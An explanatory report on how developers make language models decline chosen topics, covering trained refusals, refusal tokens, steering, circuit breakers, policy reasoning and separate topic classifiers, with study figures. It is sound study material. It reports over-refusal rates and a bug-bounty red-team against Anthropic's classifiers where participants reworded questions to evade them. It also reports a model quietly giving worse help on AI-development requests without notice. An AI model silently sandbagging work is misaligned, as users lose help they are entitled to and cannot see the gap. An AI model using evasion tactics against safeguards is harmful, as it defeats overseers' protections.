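# Training language models to refuse topics, and how reliable topic-based refusals are

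## What it means for a language model to refuse a topic

A language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece as a likely continuation of the text before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have further trained to hold a conversation. Developers do not want these chatbots to answer everything, and they often set the limits by topic, so that the model declines questions about subjects such as politics, medical advice or weapons. A refusal is any response that withholds the substance of what the user asked for, however it is worded.

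Such lists are contentious, so the mechanism is easier to see with an uncontroversial topic. Suppose a developer wants a model to decline everything about rivers. This example comes from *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi, 2024), which introduced SELECT, a benchmark that uses harmless subjects so that a model's existing safety training would not affect the results.

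### Knowledge first, manner afterwards

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, they run it over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), the model learns language, facts and the beginnings of reasoning at this stage. It learns facts by learning to predict text, without anyone entering them one by one. For example, a model that predicts well how sentences about the Nile end has weights that encode, in some form, where the Nile goes.

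When given a question, a pretrained model may continue with more questions, as a web page might, instead of answering. To turn the model into an assistant, the developer first fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of example conversations that each pair a request with a good reply. For the river ban, some of the examples would pair a river question with a polite refusal. In preference training, the developer then supplies two replies to the same question, marks the better one, and adjusts the weights to make that kind of reply more likely. Many developers add a round of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a scoring rule rewards the good ones. All training after pretraining is called post-training.

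The stages of training differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models with public data and intermediate versions for every stage, which makes it possible to compare them. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 45 billion afterwards, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026). Refusals make up a small part of this later training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used Olmo 3's fine-tuning mixture of 2.15 million conversations, 150,000 of them about safety, and then 270,000 preference pairs, 26,000 of them about safety. How often a model refuses can also change between steps. In *Stick to What You Know* (2026), the version of Olmo 3 that had been through preference training refused more than the version that had only been fine-tuned.

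There is fairly direct evidence that the two stages affect different things. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for the places where models store simple facts, such as which country a city is in. They gave a model a true statement and a false one, copied internal activity from the true run into the false run one position at a time, and recorded where this pushed the model's answer towards "true". In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the resulting maps from before and after full post-training correlated at 0.98 or more on every set of facts, but the pattern of activity associated with refusing changed. This post-training was not designed to suppress the facts tested, so the result does not settle how intensive training to refuse questions about rivers would affect a model's knowledge of rivers. It does show that a model can learn to refuse while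 its facts stay stored in nearly the same places.

The strong form of this view is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly everything in pretraining and that post-training only brings it out. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving with more post-training, which would be surprising if the ability were already there. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to make the dispute measurable by asking how long a program must be to reach a certain score, given a model's weights. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. Getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained could take megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training cut that by several orders of magnitude. Post-training therefore matters, but much of its effect is to make existing abilities easier to reach.

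The effects of pretraining and post-training are not fully separate. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that post-training changed more than format: it altered weights in models' early layers and changed how the models read out information they still represented. Pretraining can also affect behavior after post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, models whose pretraining included favorable text about AI still behaved better than the baseline after identical post-training.

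### Three reasons to decline

A model may decline a question about a river for reasons unrelated to a ban on the topic. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), gives three reasons, any one of which is enough for a full refusal. The question may be unanswerable as asked ("How long is the river?"). The model may not know the answer, as with an obscure tributary that appears only in a county archive. Or an answer may conflict with human values, which in practice means that a policy forbids it.

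von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, draw a coarser line and then a much finer one. They went through refusals in public post-training data, labeled more than 8,600 of them, and arrived at 16 categories in two families. "Cannot" refusals cover missing skills, missing channels (a text model asked for a picture), faulty premises and missing information. "Should not" refusals cover matters such as law, privacy, hazardous information and explicit content. A river ban belongs to the "should not" family, under a category they call chain of command: the developer has forbidden something in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message. They left that category out when they generated artificial examples, because a developer could forbid anything at all.

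The categories overlap, and von Recum and colleagues stopped trying to make them mutually exclusive. A text-only model that declines to draw a gory picture both cannot and should not draw it. This overlap makes a ban on discussing rivers harder to test. If the model declines a question about an obscure tributary, the ban may have worked, or the model may not have known the answer.

The wording of a refusal is a poor guide to its cause. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 harmful requests to 16 models and classified the responses by what the model did, what reason it gave and how it phrased the response. The models declined 77% of the time. Of those refusals, 70% appealed to ethics, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited a policy and 1% claimed inability. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals.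 Both models received the same requests, so the stated reason seems to reflect the model's usual style at least as much as the cause of the refusal. Across all models, 39% of refusals offered a safer substitute for what the user wanted. One in ten contained no outright "I can't", so a test that only searches for stock phrases will miss some refusals.

The three reasons are not fully separate inside the model either. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, wrote pairs of questions that differed in a single phrase. One pair asked when the film *Casino Royale* came out, with and without the year that identifies which film. Another asked who wrote a real novel and who wrote an invented one. They used 64 such pairs for each reason to extract a direction, a pattern of internal activity that separates questions to decline from questions to answer. Strengthening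 the pattern for one reason also changed how often the model declined for the others. They mainly studied a small model, Qwen3-4B, but *PhantomBench* (2026) offers similar evidence from models' responses. The models that most reliably declined questions about things that do not exist also tended to decline more questions about things that do. Training a model to refuse for one reason may therefore also lead it to refuse for another.

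### Where the topic flag sits

A topic-based refusal requires a signal, the topic flag, that marks the question as belonging to the listed subject. This flag can be put in several places.

A topic can be a label in the training data. To train a model to refuse questions about rivers, for example, the developer sorts example questions into river and non-river and pairs the river questions with refusals. Vasisht and colleagues used 40 questions for each banned subject, with eight refusals for each question, and mixed in five times as many ordinary answers so that the model would not learn to decline everything. The label is not kept after training, and what the model learned from it is spread through the weights, where no one can read it directly.

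Developers can also use a special token, a marker that they attach to the text and that the model learns to associate with a kind of reply. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, attached a "safe" or "unsafe" marker to each training example, then supplied a fixed marker at run time. An automatic detector classified 16.1% of a small model's replies as offensive with no marker, 6.1% with "safe" and 74.4% with "unsafe". These markers stood for tone, but a marker for a topic such as rivers would work the same way.

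A topic classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that reads the question or the answer and scores it for the topic "river". If the score is above a threshold, the system flags the text and intervenes. Engineers can log and inspect these flags and adjust the threshold without changing the main model.

Finally, the flag can be a pattern in the model's own activity. Vasisht and colleagues compared the model's activity on questions about a subject with its activity on unrelated questions, and identified the main way the two differed. When a new question produced activity close enough to that pattern, they pushed the model towards refusing. A developer can instead write "do not discuss rivers" in the system prompt. There is then no separate flag, and the model has to classify each question as it responds.

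### The choice in 2020

The choice between using a detector outside the model and training the model itself to refuse is old for this field. Xu and colleagues, at Facebook AI Research, wanted to stop the chatbot BlenderBot from offending people. They listed sensitive topics (politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex and dating) and trained a classifier on Reddit threads, using the subject of each forum as the label. When the classifier flagged a message from the user or the bot, the system discarded the bot's reply and sent a stock reply that changed the subject.

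Their alternative was to train the behavior into the model. They ran a classifier over the training conversations, this time one for offensive language, and wherever it detected any, they replaced the reply with a change of subject. The bot learned from the altered conversations and needed no classifier once it was running. Xu and colleagues saw merit in both designs. Engineers can improve a separate classifier on its own, but it complicates release and requires extra computing, and anyone who downloads the model can leave it off. They thought that in the long run, safety should be built into the model.

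Their results favored the separate layer. In tests on 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a bot, human raters found 55.0% of the unprotected bot's replies acceptable, compared with 75.6% when the behavior was trained into the bot and 87.2% when the same classifier ran separately. The topic classifier alone reached 73.3%. It also changed the subject in 8.0% of replies in ordinary, friendly conversation, and people preferred talking to the unprotected bot by 63% to 37%. It missed nearly three in ten of the test messages about medical advice.

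Xu and colleagues also tried data filtering, which removes unwanted material before training. In a small model, it cut the share of offensive replies from 15.9% to 5.8%. But they warned that a model trained without offensive language might copy it from a user.

By 2023, refusals trained into the model itself had improved a good deal. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes work on BlenderBot's successor, which had been released to the public with a classifier and a stock reply. When the team trained the model to give that stock reply, it did so too often, and an automatic score for reply quality fell from 90.4% to 39.7%. The team fixed this by varying the reply so that it named the subject, and by adding examples of safe conversations where the stock reply was wrong. The score returned to 90.4%, and safety on the most hostile conversations was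 99.6%, compared with 59.8% without the trained-in replies. The team still used a classifier alongside the model in deployment. Developers still disagree about how much to trust trained-in refusals and how much to trust classifiers.

### Four questions to put to a river ban

Whichever design the developer picks, four kinds of question show whether it works.

| Question | Right response | What it checks |
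|---|---|---|
| What are the most scenic rivers in Europe? | Decline | Abstention rate: the share of questions on the topic that the model declines |
| How long is the Nile? | Decline | Generalization: the share of questions on subtopics that it also declines |
| Why are oceans salty? | Answer | Specificity: the share of questions on related but permitted topics that it still answers |
| What flows under Tower Bridge in London? | Decline | Whether the refusal survives rewording, here without the word "river" or a river's name |

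The ocean question is needed because a model that declines everything would pass all the others. Declining the ocean question is a false refusal, which means refusing when the policy allows an answer. Some cases have no right response until somebody decides what the policy means. For example, a question about farming in ancient Egypt is hard to answer well without mentioning the Nile.

Four positions compete over what to do when the subject is more serious than rivers:

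- Train the refusal into the model, so that it travels with the weights and needs no second system.
- Put a topic classifier around the model, so that engineers can correct it separately and can block a flagged question or send it to a less capable model, an arrangement known as a fallback.
- Keep the knowledge out, by data filtering or by unlearning (further training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model), because a model cannot give away what it does not have.
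- Stop deciding by topic and look instead at what a particular answer would let someone do, giving the harmless part and withholding the dangerous detail.

Researchers disagree about where a topic's boundaries lie, such as whether a ban on discussing rivers covers the Nile but not the ocean. They also disagree about how much rewording a refusal can withstand, and whether it matters that a model that declines to discuss the Nile may still retain everything it learned about it. They interpret the record of deployed systems differently too, especially on dual-use subjects, where the same answer can help a student or a poisoner.

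## The case for training the model to decline

People who favor trained refusals argue that the model writing the reply has processed the whole conversation. If someone types "How long is it?" halfway through a conversation about the Nile, the message doesn't mention a river, but the model has the context it needs to apply a ban on rivers. It can use the same context to recognize a question that only looks forbidden, such as a request for the nearest bank. A developer can also give a topic classifier the whole conversation, but the classifier is usually a smaller model and may not have learned which cities lie on which rivers.

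Context matters more on serious subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released in September, describes tests on self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals harmful intent, but the whole conversation does. OpenAI also trained the model to apply stricter limits on some subjects when the company knows or predicts that the user is under 18, so the same model can give different replies to the same question.

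The second argument is that training is simpler than filtering. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, call input and output filters cumbersome and resource-intensive. They say an advantage of their own training method is that the finished model needs no extra computation.

The third reason is that the trained behavior comes with every copy of the model's weights, whereas anyone who downloads a model can leave a separate classifier off. Companies that keep their weights private also want the model to decline without help from other safeguards. OpenAI runs its main safety tests with those safeguards switched off to check that the model meets the company's standard by itself.

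All this assumes that training can produce a refusal that follows the subject. Developers have several ways to try.

### Pairing questions with replies

The simplest is supervised fine-tuning on examples of what to decline and what to answer. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, used it for a ban much wider than one on rivers. They wanted a model that would do one job, such as judging whether a review is favorable, and decline everything else. Each permitted question came with the correct answer from an existing dataset. Each forbidden one came with the sentence "I cannot answer that." Training then adjusts the model to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

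L = L_gen + λ·L_rej

L_gen, the generation loss, measures how badly the model predicts the correct answers to permitted questions, and L_rej, the rejection loss, measures how badly it predicts the refusal after forbidden ones. Both are calculated from the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. A token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one given 0.01 adds about 4.6. At the start of training, the model is nearly certain to answer a question about the Nile, so the refusal is improbable and L_rej is large. Each training step then makes the refusal a little more likely.

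Training needs both terms. The model would never learn to decline from L_gen alone, but if L_rej were the only term, it could reach a low loss by declining everything, since nothing would penalize a refusal to explain why oceans are salty. The number λ sets how much L_rej counts relative to L_gen. Yunis and colleagues used λ = 1, which weights errors on refusals and answers equally. A higher value should produce more refusals, but worse or fewer answers.

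They calculated the loss only on the replies so that the model would not memorize a small set of questions. They also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones. This reduces the computation enough that a developer who did not build the model can do the training.

### Ranking a refusal against an answer

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model only on good replies, while direct preference optimization, a common form of preference training, pairs each good reply with a bad one. For a question about the Nile, the preferred reply is the refusal and the dispreferred reply is the river's length. For the ocean question, the preferred reply is the explanation and the dispreferred reply is "I cannot answer that." Every permitted question thus explicitly trains the model against false refusals.

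The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(β·[Δ(preferred) − Δ(dispreferred)])

Δ is the logarithm of the ratio of a reply's current probability to its probability before training, and the function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Both Δ terms start at zero, so the loss starts at about 0.69. It falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the other. A higher value of the constant β keeps the model closer to its original behavior.

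Developers usually run this after supervised fine-tuning. In early trials for *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) found that they needed the supervised stage to get the refusals they wanted, and they concentrated on it.

### A marker before the reply

Both methods set the refusal rate during training. If the finished model declines too often, the developer has to change the mix of examples and train again. Jain and colleagues looked for a way to adjust the rate after training.

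The researchers put a special token at the start of every reply in the training data, one token for refusals and another for answers. The model learned to produce the token first and then a matching reply. The model predicts this token itself, whereas engineers supplied the "safe" and "unsafe" markers of 2020 at run time. Because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the developer can see how probable a refusal is before the reply begins. The developer chooses a threshold, T, between 0 and 1, and the software inserts the refusal token whenever its probability exceeds T, so a lower threshold gives more refusals.

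Giving each category of refusal its own token lets developers set a separate threshold for each. The software finds the most likely refusal token and inserts it if the developer has selected that category and the token's probability meets the threshold. To save compute when choosing thresholds, Jain and colleagues checked which token the model would produce for each test question instead of generating full replies.

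They trained Llama 3 8B on ordinary conversations plus CoCoNot, a public dataset with about 10,000 refusals in five categories and about 1,000 borderline questions, which resemble the ones to decline but which the model should answer. The categories are reasons for declining, such as safety or an incomplete question, rather than subjects like rivers. The mechanism doesn't rule out a token for rivers, but the model has to be able to tell the categories apart. One category, requests that treat the model as a person, included many questions about stocks and other financial topics that fit other categories equally well. When the team suppressed that category's token, the model often produced another refusal token instead.

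The test had 1,000 questions the model should decline and 379 it should answer. Jain and colleagues scored it with F1, which combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of the 1,000 questions that the model declined, and has a maximum of 1. Adding a single refusal token raised F1 from 0.918 to 0.940 without any threshold adjustment. The version with five category tokens scored 0.935. Setting T to 0.1 for two categories with low refusal rates raised this to 0.946, while false refusals on the borderline questions rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. Applying the same threshold to the single token raised false refusals from 13.3% to 22.8%. Separate tokens therefore let a developer increase refusals in one category without causing many more false refusals in the others.

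Replies do not always match the token they begin with. A judge model classified 29 of the 1,048 replies that began with the refusal token as answers, and 46 of the 323 that began with the answer token as refusals. Many of the 29 opened by disclaiming any personal opinion and then discussed the question anyway.

### One vector for the topic, another for the refusal

Another approach, which Vasisht and colleagues used, leaves the weights unchanged and steers the model's internal activity towards refusal while it runs. At each layer, that activity is a vector, or long list of numbers, and the software adds a second vector to it. If the software adds this second vector every time, the model also declines harmless questions. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, made the steering depend on the topic.

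They first extracted a behavior vector for refusal. They took 100 ordinary instructions and attached 100 typical openings of a refusal or of a helpful reply, which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. They recorded the model's activity on the openings and calculated the main direction in which the two kinds differed. They extracted a condition vector in the same way from questions on a topic and questions off it. At run time, the software applies this rule:

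h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h))·α·v

The current activity is h, the condition vector is c and the behavior vector is v. The term proj_c h is the part of h that lies along c, and sim measures how closely h points in the same direction as that part. The function f returns 1 if the similarity passes a threshold and 0 if it does not. The number α sets how strongly the software adds v. For the ocean question, f should return 0, which leaves the activity unchanged, while for the Nile question it should return 1, and the software adds the refusal vector from then on.

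An automated search picks the layer, the threshold and the side of the threshold that counts as "on topic". In Hermes 2 Pro, a model with 8 billion parameters, the best check for harmful requests was at the seventh layer. With this check in place, the model's refusals of harmful requests rose from 19.3% to 83.3%, and its refusals of harmless ones from 1.0% to 2.4%. A developer can also join topics with "or" so that the model declines any of them, or reverse the comparison so that it declines everything except the chosen topic. The reversed rule worked better for topics that differ more in meaning from the others. In tests, confining a model to hate speech was easier than confining it to legal opinions.

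Some evidence suggests that refusal and topic are separate enough for this division of labor. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. The researchers built one refusal vector from 32 questions that raised safety concerns, and another from rewritten questions that kept the same subjects but made inability the natural reason to decline. With the new vector, the steered model still refused almost every time, but refusals that cited inability rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. The kind of refusal changed although the subjects did not, which suggests that a refusal vector alone is a poor topic detector.

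Steering counts as a trained refusal only in a loose sense, because it does not train the weights. It is also less portable, because the steering vectors sit in the software that runs the model, and someone who downloads only the weights does not get them. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) describes a way to write selective refusals into the weights by editing a limited part of them. In Gemma 3 4B, however, an edit aimed at crime also raised refusals of a benchmark's legal questions from 40% to 100%.

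### Turning the model's activity aside

Zou and colleagues' method, circuit breaking, changes the model's weights but trains on its internal activity instead of on the wording of a refusal. It uses two collections of text. One contains material the model should never produce, including harmful answers. The other contains material it should keep handling as before: ordinary conversations, harmless requests that look harmful and, for a model that already refuses well, some examples of proper refusals.

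The team keeps a frozen copy of the original model, runs both versions on the same text, and compares their activity. On permitted text, the retain loss is the distance between the two:

L_retain = ‖rep_original − rep_new‖

It is zero if nothing has changed, so it holds the permitted activity still. On rejected text, the rerouting loss is

L_reroute = max(0, cos(rep_original, rep_new))

The cosine is 1 when the two versions' activity points in the same direction and 0 when the directions are at right angles. Lowering this loss turns the new activity away from the old until they are at right angles, where the loss reaches zero and has no further effect. Over a run of T steps, the weight on rerouting at step t is α(1 − t/2T) and the weight on retaining is α·t/2T, so training begins entirely on rerouting and ends with equal weight on both.

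If rivers were the refused topic, the trained model's internal activity on a passage about the Nile would no longer resemble the activity that the original model used to write such passages. The model may then produce incoherent text instead of a polite refusal. Zou and colleagues suggest adding a detector that stops the reply when this happens and shows the user a message.

This training is attractive because it targets the model's answers, so the developer does not have to foresee every question. People can ask about the Nile in endless ways, but the answers all have to contain information about the Nile. Coverage still depends on the training examples. Zou and colleagues split their data into six categories of harm and trained a model on each. Protection was strong within the training category, and it carried over to other categories better when the training category was broad, such as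 harmful and illegal activities, than when it was narrow, such as cybercrime.

Yunis and colleagues adapted circuit breaking to their narrow-purpose models. They found that it altered the model's activity throughout the user's text, while supervised fine-tuning and preference training altered it only near the end. Small differences in the number of training steps could also change the results of circuit breaking a great deal, and the best layers to target varied from model to model.

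### Reasoning over a written policy

All the methods so far leave the rule implicit in examples. *Deliberative alignment* (2024), OpenAI's paper on how it trained its early reasoning models, argued that making a model infer the policy from labeled examples alone uses data inefficiently and puts the boundary between answering and refusing in the wrong places. OpenAI also argued that such a model has to reply at once, so it can't work through borderline cases. It proposed teaching the model the text of the policy and training it to reason about that text before replying.

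The procedure had four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
2. Put the relevant part of the policy in the system prompt, give the model a question, and record its reasoning and its reply. A scoring model with access to the policy filters out the poor ones.
3. Remove the policy from the prompt and fine-tune the model on what remains. It now has to produce the relevant rules from memory.
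4. Use reinforcement learning, with the same scoring model supplying the reward, to improve the reasoning.

Nobody has to write the model's replies by hand. For rivers, the policy might be "Decline questions about rivers, including named ones, but answer questions about seas." If asked what flows under Tower Bridge, the model could reason that the bridge crosses the Thames, which is a river, and that it should therefore decline under the policy, even if no earlier example mentioned Tower Bridge.

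OpenAI reported that its o1 model produced fewer harmful answers and fewer false refusals than GPT-4o. Outside researchers have since tried related methods on open models. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes a version in which a weaker model learns from reasoning written by a stronger model that was given the policy. Larger teacher models produced safer training material. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fine-tuned three models on reasoning that justified each decision, and all three made fewer false refusals than versions trained on plain question-and-reply pairs. That supports OpenAI's argument about boundaries, although the reasoning in this experiment did not have to come from a written policy.

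### What the laboratories report in 2026

OpenAI's standard method now includes training models to follow written policies. According to the GPT-6 Astra card, the company uses reinforcement learning to train its models to reason before they answer, which helps them follow its guidelines. For biology, OpenAI trains the model to handle dangerous requests safely and trains its classifiers separately, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same questions. The training examples come from real use, artificial data and mixtures of the two, some seeded with threat scenarios.

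OpenAI has also trained the model to follow a second, stricter boundary, which OpenAI can switch on for users it considers high-risk. With this setting on, the model declines most of the dual-use cybersecurity requests it would normally accept. As with refusal tokens, the aim is for one set of weights to refuse more or less as the situation requires.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the model's responses were safe for 99.8% of severe requests and 97.0% of dual-use ones, and it avoided a false refusal on 97.8% of harmless ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 94.3%, 91.1% and 98.9%, so the gain in safety came with slightly more false refusals. OpenAI also trains its models to give the harmless part of an answer, so a safe response is not always a refusal.

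Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports very low rates of false refusal, but also some worse responses in discussions of suicide and self-harm. The company largely addressed these by changing the system prompt in its claude.ai app. The card for the 5.1 versions also reports that the model rarely declined harmless requests on sensitive topics. It responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and safety instructions in the system prompt helped. A system prompt is quicker to change than a model's weights, but the fix applies only within the app, while a trained refusal would apply wherever the model is used.

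Anthropic treats one topic differently, limiting how effective Claude is on requests to help develop advanced language models, such as requests to build the systems that pretrain them. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the June card's passage on these requests. A newsletter, Natural20's *Mythos 5 just got released*, reports that the possible means include steering vectors and light fine-tuning, and that the user gets no notice. If so, topic-dependent steering has moved from research into a commercial product, though here it makes the help worse instead of producing an open refusal.

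### How many examples it takes

The research versions of these methods need little data by the standards of language models.

| Method | Examples used | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2,048 questions to decline and 2,048 to answer | Yunis and colleagues |
| Preference training | The same questions, each with two ranked replies | Yunis and colleagues |
| Preference training for general safety | 11,179 questions with ranked replies | Nguyen and colleagues |
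| Refusal tokens | About 10,000 refusals and 1,000 borderline answers, plus ordinary conversations | Jain and colleagues |
| Conditional steering | 700 questions on the topic and 3,500 off it, plus the 10,000 pairs for the refusal vector | Lee and colleagues |
| Circuit breaking | 150 training steps with batches of 16, taking 20 minutes on one processor | Zou and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning | 4,000 safety questions and 16,000 ordinary ones | Nguyen and colleagues |

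The minimum number of examples can be much lower than the researchers used. Yunis and colleagues found that most of their methods worked quite well with as few as 128 examples. Preference training kept improving as they added more, while circuit breaking had problems with larger sets. Extra examples soon stopped helping conditional steering. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because the method relies on distinctions the model already represents.

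### Subject or wording

The main objection to trained refusals is that a few hundred examples can fit many different rules. Suppose the developer wants the model to decline questions about rivers. If every forbidden example contains the word "river" and none of the permitted ones does, the rule "decline questions containing the word 'river'" fits the data equally well. Because training only lowers the loss on the examples, the model may learn either rule. If it learns the second, it may answer a question about Tower Bridge and decline one about a film with "river" in its title.

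The mistake can also make a ban too broad. Jain and colleagues trained a model to decline questions about events that were undated or too recent for it to have learned about. With only 200 such refusals in the training data, the model also learned to decline other questions more often. Training on these refusals alone raised its refusal rate on TriviaQA, a set of ordinary trivia questions, from about zero to about 15%.

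Defenders of trained refusals reply that these faults come from the training examples and that better examples correct them. Training the model to decline more varied questions can widen a ban that is too narrow. When Yunis and colleagues increased the number of different tasks in their forbidden set, supervised fine-tuning became much better at declining requests unlike those in training. It gave the best results of the methods they compared when the examples were diverse, but circuit breaking did better when there was little diversity. A developer banning the topic of rivers would therefore include questions about named rivers, tributaries, floods and bridges, in many phrasings, some without the word "river".

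Training on borderline examples narrows a ban that is too broad. When Jain and colleagues added one answerable question about a dated event for every refusal, refusals stopped spreading to other kinds of question. A much smaller proportion also helped. In their main experiment, a model trained on refusals and ordinary conversations declined 31.8% of the borderline test questions. Adding one borderline example for every ten refusals cut this to 18.2%, and the refusal token lowered it further to 13.3%. The training data included ordinary conversations throughout, so answers to unrelated questions were not enough to teach the model where the ban ended. It also needed answers to questions just outside the ban. For a ban on rivers, these would be questions about oceans, lakes and financial banks.

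The reply is convincing for confusions that the developer has anticipated. It is weaker for the rest, because someone has to think of a borderline case before writing an example of it. Even the well-trained models of Yunis and colleagues declined less reliably on kinds of task that were not in their training. A written policy eases the problem, since one sentence can cover cases that nobody listed, but someone still has to decide how it applies to borderline cases, such as whether a canal counts as a river.

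## The case for a separate topic classifier

Suppose a developer discovers that its ban on questions about rivers also blocks questions about canals. If the developer trained the ban into the model, it has to write new examples, train the model again and check that nothing else has changed. If a separate topic classifier does the blocking, the developer can retrain the classifier without changing the model that writes the answers. The classifier is smaller, so retraining it also takes less time and computing power. This matters most when the developer is still deciding what to block.

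The developer can also adjust the classifier's threshold. A lower threshold catches more forbidden questions but blocks more harmless ones. Refusal tokens offer a similar control, but only in a model that already produces them. Engineers can test the classifier by itself, either on saved conversations or on live ones that it scores but doesn't block.

### From written rules to a stopped reply

Anthropic calls its version constitutional classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules describing restricted and allowed content. The constitution for chemical weapons lists purifying restricted chemicals as restricted content and explaining high-school chemistry as allowed content.

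Next, a language model without safety training writes questions for the categories on both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. The team creates more examples by translating, paraphrasing and disguising these, so that the classifier does not depend on one wording. The team also adds a large pool of ordinary, harmless text.

The allowed list limits how often the classifier flags harmless questions, much as borderline examples limit how often a trained model refuses them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes a classifier with downloadable weights, applies the same idea to the context of a question. Its rules list legitimate settings such as journalism, victim support and legal discussion. Its developers use these to build harmless examples that share a topic and vocabulary with harmful ones but differ in intent.

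Anthropic trained two classifiers on this material. One reads the user's question. The other reads the answer while the model is writing it and, after every token, estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. For an answer of T tokens, training minimizes

L = λ·L_text + Σ BCE(y, p_t), summed from t = 1 to T

Here y is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and p_t is the estimate after t tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, equals −log p_t for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p_t) for a harmless one, so an estimate close to the wrong extreme adds far more loss than one near 0.5. L_text, weighted by λ, is the usual next-token prediction loss, which discourages the classifier from overfitting its training examples.

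If an answer begins "Europe's most scenic", the estimate should be low, because many permitted answers begin that way. If the next words are "stretch of the Danube", the estimate should jump, and once it passes the threshold the system stops the reply. Because the system can't undo a stop, Anthropic gradually replaced p_t during training with the highest estimate so far. An early false alarm then increases the classifier's loss at every later token.

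The last step is to choose the thresholds. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most forbidden requests within fixed limits on false alarms. For example, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate on ordinary conversations with several turns by no more than half a percentage point. Developers can decide separately whether the system blocks the reply or uses a fallback after a flag.

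### What the first versions blocked

Anthropic's first prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company invited 405 people to try to get past it and obtain answers to ten forbidden questions, with prizes of up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody found a single method that produced answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

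An improved version covered only chemical weapons and had a longer list of allowed content, new thresholds and a smaller underlying model. In automated tests it blocked 95% of attempts to get forbidden answers, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. On 5,000 real conversations it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, and it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, and when the team applied the improved method to the prototype's wider list of weapons, the false-alarm rate on real traffic was about 1.74%.

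Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer contributed, using a sample of the prompts from the trial. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. Trained refusals lowered that to about 14%. Adding a classifier on questions cut it to 2%, and adding one on answers as well cut it to 0.5%, so the classifiers accounted for most of the reduction on these prompts. The starting figure is low, probably because participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers. Trained refusals have improved since then, so the classifiers' advantage may be smaller today.

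### Why most flags can be wrong

When dangerous questions are rare, most of the questions a classifier flags can be harmless, even if its false-alarm rate is only one or two percent. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 questions, of which 100 are dangerous. A classifier that catches 99% of the dangerous questions and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag 99 dangerous questions and 19,998 harmless ones.

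| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 19,998 | 20,097 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 979,902 | 979,903 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 20,097 flags are correct, or about 0.5%. Someone whose question sets off the classifier is almost certainly harmless, even though the classifier misses only one dangerous question in a hundred. Catching that one too would barely change the proportion of correct flags. A lower false-alarm rate would change it, but the rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.01% for half of the flags to be correct.

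Whether 0.5% is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does. This classifier raises about 202 false alarms for each dangerous question it catches, so it is worth running if answering one dangerous question would do more than 202 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one. That is easy to believe when the topic is biological weapons, though it would be absurd for rivers. Falling back to a weaker model makes false alarms less harmful, because the user still gets an answer.

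### A cheap check, then a careful one

A second classifier can remove many false alarms. Suppose it reads only the 20,097 flagged questions and flags 99% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the harmless ones. About 98 dangerous and 1,000 harmless questions remain flagged, so about 9% of the final flags are correct. The improvement would be smaller if the harmless questions that mislead the first classifier also tend to mislead the second.

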